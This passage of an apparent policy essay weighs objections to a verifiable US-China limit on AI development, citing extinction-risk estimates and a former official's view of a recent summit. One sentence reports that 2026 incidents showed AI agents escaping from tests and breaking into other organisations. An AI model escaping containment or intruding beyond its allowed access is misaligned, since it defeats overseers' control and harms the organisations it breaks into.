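The worry about China is strongest against slowing down alone and much weaker against a limit that both countries can verify, since neither would lose ground to the other. Its force therefore depends on how good the inspectors are. The objection about evidence is harder to answer. The incidents of 2026 showed that agents can escape from tests and break into other organisations, but people recovered from all of them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten, as Scher and colleagues say many experts do, can justify very burdensome precautions, while someone who puts it at one in a hundred thousand would see a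 decades-long halt as an enormous loss. No measurement yet available would force either to change their mind.

For now, the American and Chinese governments' interests favour modest steps. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that September's summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries now allow. He thinks America is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
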